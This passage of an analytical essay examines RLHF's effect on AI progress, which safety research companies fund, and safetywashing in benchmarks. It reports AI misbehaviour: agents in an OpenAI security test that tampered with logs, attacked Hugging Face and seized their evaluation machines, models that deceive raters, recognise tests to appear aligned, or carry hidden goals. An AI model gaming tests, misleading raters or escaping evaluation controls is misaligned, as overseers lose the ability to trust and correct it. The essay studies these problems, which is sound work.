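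Christiano had also objected that if everything as important as ChatGPT got this much credit, the credits would add up to far more than the total. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection, which is that the variances of independent causes add up, rather than the sizes of their effects. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

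### From dollars to weeks

Christiano and Habryka had roughly settled the question of money, but they still disagreed about how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work) would arrive. Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of 2–5% in investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, and that an increase lasting only a year would bring it less than a week closer. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it one to four weeks closer, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

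Habryka thought that much of the money attracted by ChatGPT would go directly into building AGI, so each dollar would speed it up three to five times as much as an average dollar spent on AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by this factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka's own estimate was higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much fiercer, and because he expected the extra investment to attract more. Apart from the speedup, he worried about Microsoft and Google both committing to AGI, because he expected them to be less careful than the existing laboratories and to make regulation harder.

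The results depend heavily on total investment. Another commenter thought Habryka's figure was far too high and guessed that the major companies would invest a combined $50 billion or so in 2023. If that were the whole market and ChatGPT still added $10 billion, the increase would be 20%. Christiano's conversion from investment to time would then give about 8 to 10 weeks, even without Habryka's multiplier.

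These figures are for ChatGPT, and RLHF was only part of it. Habryka gave RLHF at least half of the credit, which makes its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. If that means RLHF deserves a tenth of the credit, a number he never gave, his estimate of one to four weeks falls to between one and three days.

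Christiano also estimated the effect of his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early language-model training as well as RLHF. His "wild guess" was that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He thought this put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. Comparing these few days with Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks exaggerates their disagreement, because Christiano was estimating the effect of his own work, while Habryka's figure was for a product that came out almost two years after Christiano had left.

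### Could OpenAI have done without RLHF?

Most of the remaining disagreement about RLHF depends on how good the alternatives were. A rough comparison is possible between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human raters had scored highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. One developer who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one from there to text-davinci-003. Another person, who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with poor results, found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. Both are personal impressions, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the models. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well OpenAI would have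 done without such ratings.

In February 2023, Habryka thought he had better evidence. Microsoft had released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that behaved aggressively towards users. Relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, Habryka called it "economically unviable" and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough. One reply was that Microsoft had simply done a poor job. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although neither of those two had been trained with RLHF.

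Another reader suggested that RLHF only modestly affects the quality of a chatbot's best answers but has a larger effect on how often it gives terrible ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how often it gives terrible answers. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, and it would explain why people who compared good answers reached different conclusions from people who watched Sydney. It also suggests that the harmlessness part of RLHF had some commercial value in 2023.

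Schulman's account falls between the two positions. Patel asked him whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools for adjusting models. Schulman answered that somebody with access to GPT-3.5 could have got fairly close without reinforcement learning, but not by training once on conversations written by people. They would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers. This would have taken considerable work, and Schulman said the process looks a bit more like reinforcement learning.

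It is harder to judge whether somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. Christiano thought Schulman would have, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away if people had argued forcefully that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted to see teams working on RLHF at organisations with no connection to Christiano. The only other laboratory he knew of with its own system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees. Google and Meta adopted RLHF later, but they had seen ChatGPT before they released Bard and Llama 2-Chat, so their choice doesn't show what they would have done without ChatGPT's example.

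Habryka recalls people arguing, before ChatGPT, that RLHF could not be a major commercial obstacle, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would have been working on it. If he is right about its value, companies spent years overlooking a method worth billions of dollars. That contradicts the neglectedness rule's assumption that companies foresee the profit from such methods and pay to find them. RLHF would then be an excellent example for the adoption rule, but the safety researchers who developed it would also have done more to accelerate AI. If Christiano is right, they did little harm, but RLHF is a weaker example for the adoption rule because the products would have been nearly as good without their work.

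### Inevitable or harmful

One reader argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if companies would have developed the technique anyway, and was harmful if they would not have, because it advanced capabilities.

Christiano rejected both halves of the reader's argument. Doing something sooner or differently matters even if it was bound to happen, and he thinks this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. By the reader's logic, building larger language models would also have made no difference, since somebody would have done it for other reasons. If RLHF was avoidable, its effect on capabilities was a downside to weigh against its benefits, which doesn't alone make the work harmful on balance, and he remarked that LessWrong has some negative effects too.

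The first reply is correct but incomplete, because an early start brings forward both the benefits and the drawbacks. Suppose OpenAI's safety team had a working method in 2019 and companies would otherwise have developed one in early 2023. Safety researchers would gain more than three years to study it, while companies would gain only a few months if they had no product to use it in before late 2022. On these invented dates, being early favours safety, and Christiano says his team was working on RLHF before it mattered commercially. But his admission about Curie also applies here. If most of the follow-up research did not work until the models were much larger, safety researchers could not use a large part of those three years.

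The reader also argued that capabilities are far easier to advance than alignment, so any side effects on capabilities would outweigh progress on alignment. Christiano answered that this does not change how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, because the speed-up depends on how much they contribute compared with everyone else, and if progress is easy for them, it is easy for everyone else too.

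Christiano has weighed acceleration differently at different times. His 2023 essay argued that slowing AI by withholding RLHF would partly backfire, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then catch up abruptly. That October he told Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, but much less harmful than speeding up AI in general, because it had also prompted governments to start preparing. He guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, faster progress later would cancel half to two-thirds of the delay. He still thought alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

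He explained in the same interview why this balance could change. If slower progress were useful only because it left more time for alignment research, the harm from alignment research speeding up progress would hardly ever outweigh the benefit of the research. But governments also use the time to write rules and set up institutions, and the more they accomplish per month, the more each lost month matters.

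### Does RLHF hide problems?

Another criticism of RLHF is that it hides problems. Human raters mark down answers that look bad, so the model stops giving them, but answers that look good and are bad remain. The developers then see fewer warning signs and may feel safe when they are not. Wei Dai has since extended this worry to other visible safety problems.

A survey by Casper and colleagues describes a robotics experiment in which people rated a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image, and the system learned to move the hand in front of the object so that it appeared to be reaching for it. Text can also fool raters. In another experiment the survey cites, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

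Christiano first answers that researchers can still study models without RLHF. They can also train a model on the judgments of weak raters and have stronger raters check the results, which shows how the model exploits the weak raters' mistakes. RLHF therefore makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failure he most wants to understand. This helps researchers who set out to look for such failures, but not a manager who tries the finished product, likes its responses and approves the release.

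He also answers the worry about a false sense of security by arguing that companies that avoided RLHF would have noticed crude failures and fixed them later with RLHF or another superficial method. He thinks it unreasonably optimistic to expect crude failures to force anyone to find a deep solution. He is probably right about companies that already have a product to sell. But a crude failure can delay a release while the company fixes it, and Habryka's argument about Sydney suggests that the delay might have been considerable without RLHF.

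### The failures that remain

The survey by Casper and colleagues divides the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could solve and those that would require a different method. Biased or careless raters belong to the first group. The second includes people's inability to judge very difficult work and a model's ability to gain approval by misleading them. It can be hard to tell how much RLHF contributes to a problem. Sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, already occurs in models that have only learned to predict text. RLHF can make it worse, but in 2023 it was still unclear how much of it RLHF caused.

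Christiano had already accepted one version of this concern in the discussion of his 2023 essay, where he agreed that models trained with RLHF would probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even by harmful means. By 2026 he was treating the general problem as urgent. He told reporters in October that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

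In November, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series named after the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reproduces the opening, where Christiano says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can no longer stop them. He would put the chance at about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the chance is much lower because developers won't do that, but he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself.

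He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion, and his own estimates have changed quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In a November interview, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He had become more worried in the previous two months because AI had made enormous progress in mathematics and computer science, and because data from Anthropic suggested that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed.

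The lectures connect the danger to training. In Wiblin's summary, Christiano's view is that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. If developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano's main example is a test of computer security skills at OpenAI, in which AI agents cheated to get a good grade. They tampered with logs, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation.

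This is weaker evidence against RLHF than it may seem. The agents were trying to do well on a security test, not to win a human rater's approval, and developers now do much of their reinforcement learning with automatic scoring. Models that learned to write pleasing answers and models that learned to pass tests may both exploit their graders, but the second group could have learned to do so without RLHF.

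The warning counts more heavily against Christiano's defence of his early work. He developed RLHF so that researchers could start on its harder successors. Nine years later, by Wiblin's summary, none of the available fixes is reliable yet. Christiano never promised that the successors would be ready in time, and the field may know more about how models exploit their graders because RLHF gave researchers something to study. He also says that his clearest forecasting mistake was underestimating the speed of progress. If AGI is only a year or two away, a few weeks of acceleration use up a larger share of the remaining time than they seemed to in 2023, when he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 15%.

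### Judging a rule by one success

RLHF refutes the strongest version of each rule. Safety researchers developed the method when most experts thought it impractical, and companies adopted it without any law requiring them to, so work that turns out to be profitable isn't always work that companies are already doing. Every leading laboratory came to use the method, but this didn't remove the danger that most worried its inventors, so adoption isn't enough.

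We can't use the RLHF case to estimate how often a safety project will turn out this way. People discuss RLHF because it succeeded, and they rarely discuss the safety methods from 2017 that no company used. Irving and Christiano had similar hopes for debate and amplification, a related plan in which people use AI assistants to judge difficult work, but neither became the basis of a product like ChatGPT. We also can't rerun the years after 2017 without the safety team, so two well-informed people could agree about the money and still give estimates of the weeks that differ several-fold.

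RLHF may also be an unusually easy case. Christiano told Patel that he had pretty much expected somebody to develop it at some point, so his contribution was mostly to make it happen sooner. He has since chosen a project that, he said in 2023, might never happen otherwise, even if it is a good idea. The Alignment Research Center, which he founded, is looking for mathematical ways to explain a model's behaviour. According to BetaKit, he puts the project's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

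## Which safety research companies fund and which they leave alone

The neglectedness rule assumes that companies will pay for safety research that earns them money and leave the rest alone. Data on papers, staff and funding can test this assumption more broadly than the history of RLHF can, although none of them measures exactly what we want to know.

### What three companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to help governments and charitable funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

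Improving human feedback, which includes RLHF, accounted for 39% of the papers. Interpretability accounted for 24%, robustness (making systems behave reliably on unusual or hostile inputs) for 13%, and safety evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or tendencies) for 11%. These four areas made up 69 of the 80 papers, and no other area had more than three.

The study found only one paper on model organisms of misalignment. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately build to show a failure such as deception, much as biologists study mice when they can't experiment on people. The study found two papers on safety by design, which means building AI in a way that gives theoretical grounds, such as a mathematical proof, for expecting it to be safe. It found none on multi-agent safety, which deals with dangers that arise when AI systems interact, such as a model colluding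 with another model that is supposed to supervise it.

Delaney and colleagues then considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. RLHF does all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content, and more helpful. Among human feedback methods, they expected companies to prefer those nearly ready to use over more speculative ones such as debate.

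Model organisms do badly by the same standards. News that a company has built a deceptive AI could alarm the public, and the results could give legislators a reason to regulate. A court might also be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had revealed the danger. According to the study, model organisms were also simpler than the best models, so they would teach companies little about improving their products.

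This idea of commercial value is broader than revenue alone, and it explains more of the research companies do. Safety evaluations, for instance, do little for customers but help a company satisfy regulators. However, three possible motives can explain almost any research after a company has done it. The analysis is more informative when it predicts that companies won't do a kind of research.

A crowded area may still need outsiders. A company has a reason to design safety tests that its own models will pass, and so does a contractor that wants more work from the company. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommended that governments and philanthropists support evaluations however much companies spend on them. A ranking by neglectedness alone would not reflect this need, because it measures total effort regardless of who makes it.

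### What the count leaves out

The study covers only published papers, and companies have good reasons to keep some research secret. Publishing a defence against jailbreaks may help attackers get round it, and publishing a method that improves the product helps competitors. Commercially valuable research is therefore especially likely to be missing from the count. Honesty research is a possible example. Delaney and colleagues thought more truthful models would be extremely valuable to companies, but found only three papers on the subject. Companies may have been working on it privately. If they instead overlooked a profitable safety problem, that would contradict the prediction.

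The figure of 0% for multi-agent safety is also misleading. The researchers searched company websites and looked for certain words in the titles of papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. This missed relevant work, including Melting Pot, a set of DeepMind tests for how AI agents cooperate. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, though it didn't describe its work as safety.

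The analysis of incentives leaves out the values of the people running the companies. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks, but Delaney and colleagues couldn't tell how this affected the companies' choice of research, and thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, which may reflect its founders' interests more than any incentive that all companies share. Leaving out values weakens the study as a forecast but makes it a good test of the neglectedness rule, because its predictions come from incentives alone.

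### Checking the forecast

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain unattractive to companies. They expected companies to do somewhat more work on honesty, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model), power-seeking (an AI system's tendency to acquire resources or influence) and control (measures to prevent a misaligned model from doing damage).

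*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a later count by the research group Arb Research, sorts about 700 papers, posts and other links into research agendas. Most date from December 2024 to November 2025. The table compares the study's small categories with the closest agendas in the review.

| Research area | Company papers, 2022–24 | Forecast for companies | Items from the whole field, 2025 |
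|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 1 | Stay neglected | 17 (emergent misalignment) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Stay neglected | 24 (12 theory, 12 tools) |
| Safety by design | 2 | Stay neglected | 15 (5 guaranteed-safe AI, 10 agent foundations) |
| Control | 0 | Grow | 22 |
| Unlearning | 2 | Grow | 18 |
| Honesty | 3 | Grow | 20 (11 lie detection, 9 hidden knowledge) |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Grow | 10 (theory of AI behaviour) |

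The areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect averaged about 19 items in 2025, and the areas they expected to grow averaged about 18. The counts are rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and the two sources divide the field differently. Because the counts also include work by universities and non-profit groups, the similar averages could mean that companies entered the areas they were expected to neglect, or that outsiders did the work instead, as Delaney and colleagues had hoped.

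There is evidence that companies have started doing research on model organisms. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes an experiment in which Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. The Google DeepMind team treats such models as a standard research tool. OpenAI's midtraining experiment, in which researchers trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs, is the same kind of research. All three companies in the 2024 study have therefore built model organisms or recommended using them. The area also grew outside the companies through work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in many other ways.

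Part of the reason is technical. According to Google DeepMind, researchers have become better at training models to have chosen behaviours, even sophisticated ones such as hidden goals. They can now do this with fairly capable models, so the results are more relevant to the systems companies sell. Model organisms also became useful for a purpose the study hadn't discussed. A company that audits its models before release can test the audit on a model whose hidden goal it already knows. In that sense model organisms became part of safety evaluations, which companies already had reasons to fund. Anthropic's values probably matter too, since its researchers pioneered the approach before most of these developments, and the study had said the company might continue this work.

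A researcher choosing a project in 2024 could have read a careful analysis of company incentives, picked model organisms because companies seemed likely to avoid them, and found the area much busier within about a year. Her work could still have been valuable, particularly if she started early, but other people were more likely to do it than she had reason to think. Someone defending the prediction could say that model organisms turned out to be commercially useful after all, which may be true, but that wouldn't have helped her choose a project.

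The forecast was more accurate on multi-agent safety, at least at first. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It found that companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and that work on the safety of AI agents was notably absent. Companies have a growing interest in agents that work well together, but Delaney and colleagues expected neglect partly because it is hard to say which company is to blame when several companies' systems together cause an accident.

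An area that companies neglect, such as safety by design, may have plenty of money from elsewhere. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to guaranteed-safe AI, which aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below a chosen limit. Delaney and colleagues concluded that this area would receive a lot of attention even if companies ignored it. A researcher who looked only at company papers would have thought that almost no one worked on it. Agent foundations, which the study also counts as safety by design, had by then lost one of its main supporters, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had moved away from this work because it no longer expected results in time.

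### Papers and people

A research area can employ many people and produce few papers. The Shallow review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its behaviour, as RLHF does. Most of the industry funds this work. Yet the review lists only 18 items under the two headings for adjusting a model during and after pretraining, compared with 44 under sparse coding, a single interpretability technique. The engineers who make a company's chatbot behave well spend most of their time on the product, and much of what they learn never appears in a paper.

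Staff numbers fit the first half of the prediction well. The largest group by far works on the kind of alignment that customers notice. For comparison, the same review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. This research is meant to improve on RLHF for supervising models that surpass their supervisors, so it could matter a great deal later but is less useful to today's customers.

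Few people are looking for new safety methods that would be profitable. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that 15 people work on AE Studio's agenda, the search for negative alignment taxes, or about one for every 33 on iterative alignment. The estimate is uncertain, and a reader who works with AE Studio pointed out that the first version of the entry had invented titles for the company's papers. But the difference is too large for a modest error to matter. It suggests that companies spend heavily on profitable methods they already have, while few people deliberately search for others. This leaves room for projects that are both neglected and attractive to adopt, though companies may be doing some of the searching under other names.

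The review had nine items specifically on sandbagging, the researcher's unprofitable option in the original example, and some of its 13 items on deception may also concern it. The field is small, but she would no longer be the first to work on it.

Companies don't seem to neglect safety research overall more than universities do. In the sample Strauss and colleagues used, about 18% of the companies' papers on generative AI were about safety or reliability, against 13% of the universities' papers. Companies and universities differ more in the topics they study. Research on bias had come to depend on academics, and only 4% of company papers dealt with persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance or business liabilities such as copyright violations and hallucinations (false model output stated as fact).

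Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for this gap, because a company has little reason to publicise the harm its products cause. But the figure was only 6% for universities, which don't sell chatbots. Lack of data may partly explain the low university figure, since companies have records of how people use their systems and outsiders mostly don't. Hallucinations are also bad for business, so companies are probably trying to reduce them but may not publish the results. The 4% is therefore better evidence of what companies publish than of what they study.

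An area of safety research can grow while its share of the field shrinks. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Agent foundations fell from 18% of safety papers to 1%, but because the field grew so quickly, that works out to about 6 papers in 2020 and 13 in 2025. Interpretability fell from 56% to 33% but grew from about 20 papers to more than 400. Under the logarithmic-returns argument, the value of another researcher depends on the total effort so far, so both areas became less neglected.

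Robustness, defence and related work rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%. Businesses with public chatbots have obvious reasons to want this research, so the growth fits the idea that commercially useful topics attract researchers. But the figures don't separate company papers from university papers or show who funded them.

Silva's main concern is the harm AI does to Black people, which the study finds almost entirely missing from safety research. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Counting only safety papers would exaggerate the neglect, because another 254 papers in the sample focus on race, more than half of them at three ethics conferences. But those 254 are less than 0.4% of all the papers, so the problem is neglected on either count. Silva argues that companies' safety policies help determine which evaluations get built, and so which research gets funding. The neglect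 may have as much to do with how researchers define safety as with profit.

### Interpretability and the investors

In 2024 it was unclear whether interpretability research would be profitable for AI companies. Delaney and colleagues thought customers would hardly notice progress, although good papers might help a company recruit. A better understanding of models could lead to better products, but nobody knew which ones. Rules requiring companies to explain AI decisions would reward those that could, but companies might hesitate to fund interpretability for fear that progress would encourage such rules.

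Investors soon became more confident. Goodfire, a new company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, raised $7 million in August 2024, just after the period the study covers. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that it raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Amodei called interpretability one of the best bets for making AI models understandable and steerable. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

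That makes $207 million in three rounds, most of it from venture capital firms. Anthropic invested only $1 million, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Information. Venture capitalists expect many of their investments to fail, so the funding shows that they saw a chance of large profits, not that interpretability was already profitable.

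Goodfire offers customers help designing models and extracting scientific knowledge from them. It reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability during training. It also found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying what a medical model had learned. The work on hallucinations is a good candidate for a negative alignment tax, because it makes a model both more honest and more useful. The work on Alzheimer's disease could be very valuable without making any AI system safer. In 2020, Critch worried that interpretability might serve only commercial aims, and a company that needs revenue will be under some pressure to do the work customers will pay for.

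The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. ITHome adds that the two companies did not reach a deal, because Goodfire's managers thought it would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers.

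In November, OpenAI gave Goodfire and three other organisations access to its internal models and systems. Goodfire will analyse models during training and look for unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. This work is much closer to the problem of hidden goals than most of what Goodfire's customers had been buying. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

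It is hard to say whether profit explains OpenAI's decision. ITPro attributes it to political pressure, since California had just sued the company over 80 alleged incidents and OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments under an accord with the White House. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to act, though he criticises the company for falling short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation cost money, so both accounts are compatible with OpenAI protecting its business. But the demand appeared only after an accident, and a 2024 analysis of interpretability's commercial value could hardly have predicted when that demand would appear or how large it would be.

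### Practical without being profitable

Company researchers were also changing their approach to interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the Google DeepMind team gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can hopefully recognise as concepts. It had expected detectors built with this tool to work better in unfamiliar situations, but by and large they didn't. The tool was still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but not good enough to justify the field's effort on it.

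The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, finds a version it can test on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that pattern while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. This pattern worked better than the ones from sparse autoencoders.

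The Google DeepMind team points out that the pattern might also contain something related to bad behaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of the misalignment instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened.

This research is practical, but customers don't buy it. Like a test for sandbagging, it helps the developer check whether a model's good results are genuine. Anthropic paid for it anyway, as it did for classifiers with no obvious benefit to ordinary customers. Google DeepMind's team also denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. Employees might say this even if it weren't true, but the team distinguishes its work from applied interpretability, which deals with present uses such as monitoring for misuse. Researchers outside the AI companies had recommended a similar approach.

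Practical research can still bring commercial benefits. For example, the probes that reduced the cost of Anthropic's misuse classifiers work by reading a model's internal activity. A company may therefore fund interpretability for several reasons, since one team's results may help with a product, a safety audit and a scientific question. This makes it hard to divide the field into profitable work that companies will fund and unprofitable work that needs outsiders.

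Complete reverse-engineering might seem the part of interpretability that now most needs researchers outside the companies. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that it should continue because a full understanding would make it much easier to tell what a model is really doing, and because researchers are still finding simpler and more accurate descriptions of how parts of models work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how the practical approach judges research. It argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods that never look inside the model, the projects that survive will be those that score well, which may not be those that improve understanding.

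But work on understanding models in detail still has enough people. The Shallow review lists 44 items on sparse coding and 33 on reverse engineering, compared with 3 under pragmatic interpretability. The last figure is too low because the label was new and similar work appears under other headings. The Google DeepMind team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, but it thinks most interpretability researchers still prefer curiosity-driven basic science and that practical work on safety problems is more neglected. If so, researchers' preferences have left a gap that analyzing company profits would not have revealed.

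## Whether commercially rewarded progress is progress in safety

A company that adopts a safety method because it improves the product will judge the method by what customers notice. The method could therefore be profitable and spread to every company without reducing the worst dangers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this by asking whether models score better on safety tests simply because they have become more capable. Where that happens, a company can present an ordinary capability gain as progress in safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They want differential safety progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what general capability gains bring.

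### Comparing safety scores with capability

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results so that each test had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to give each model a capability score. The score was the model's value on the first principal component, a weighted sum of the 12 results with weights chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible between models. This component captured 70.8% of the variance, so one number described most of the differences between the models.

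They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the results of each safety test, which was scored so that higher meant safer. This correlation depends only on how the two scores rank the models. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It ranges from −100% when the rankings are opposite to 100% when they are identical.

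The capability scores in this example belong to five models from the study, but the safety results are invented.

| Model | Capability score | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.58 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 1.10 | 45% | 50% |
| C | −1.86 | 48% | 90% |
| D | −4.07 | 35% | 70% |
| E | −7.56 | 25% | 30% |

On truthfulness, only B and C have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On jailbreaks, Σd² is 18 and the correlation is 10%. A company that replaced model D with model B would gain 10 points on truthfulness without doing any truthfulness research, but would lose 20 points on jailbreaks.

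### Which tests follow capability

About half of the real safety tests followed capability closely. The table gives a selection.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Understands sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a model imitating human judges rates highly | 78.7% |
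| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

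MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for the adoption rule because they measure the kind of human preference that RLHF trains models to satisfy. Ren and colleagues concluded that these preference tests largely measure capability. For comparison, the capability tests had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because 67.5% is the average correlation between pairs of single capability tests, while each safety test was compared with a combination of 12. A combination is less noisy, so correlations with it tend to be higher. If every pair of capability tests had a correlation of 67.5%, each test would have a correlation of about 84% with the first component of all 12. By that standard, ETHICS, ANLI and TruthfulQA are hard to tell apart from capability tests, but Chatbot Arena also reflects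 something besides capability. That may not be safety, since users may like a friendly tone.

The negative correlations are more worrying. The one for weapons knowledge follows almost by definition, because a model that knows more biology knows more dangerous biology. But a more capable model doesn't have to be more sycophantic. The sycophancy correlation was nearly the same among raw models (−65.6%), so training on human ratings is probably not the only cause. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may rise with capability while scores on tests of moral behaviour don't, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

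### Two ways to score the same property

How strongly a property correlates with accuracy can depend on how researchers measure the property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. One measure of calibration, root mean square calibration error, captures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. Among the chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%, compared with 95.5% for the Brier score, another common measure.

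The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. If one model is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure, and another is right 90% of the time and always claims to be 90% sure, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A company that replaced the first model with the second could report the lower score as a large improvement in calibration, although calibration had not changed.

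Ren and colleagues found a real case of this kind in BBQ, a test of social bias. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer and a model may fall back on a stereotype. BBQ's creators also included questions where the text does contain the answer, as a comparison. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, while scores on the comparison questions had a correlation of 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second kind of score as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

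### Aiming at what capability gains don't bring

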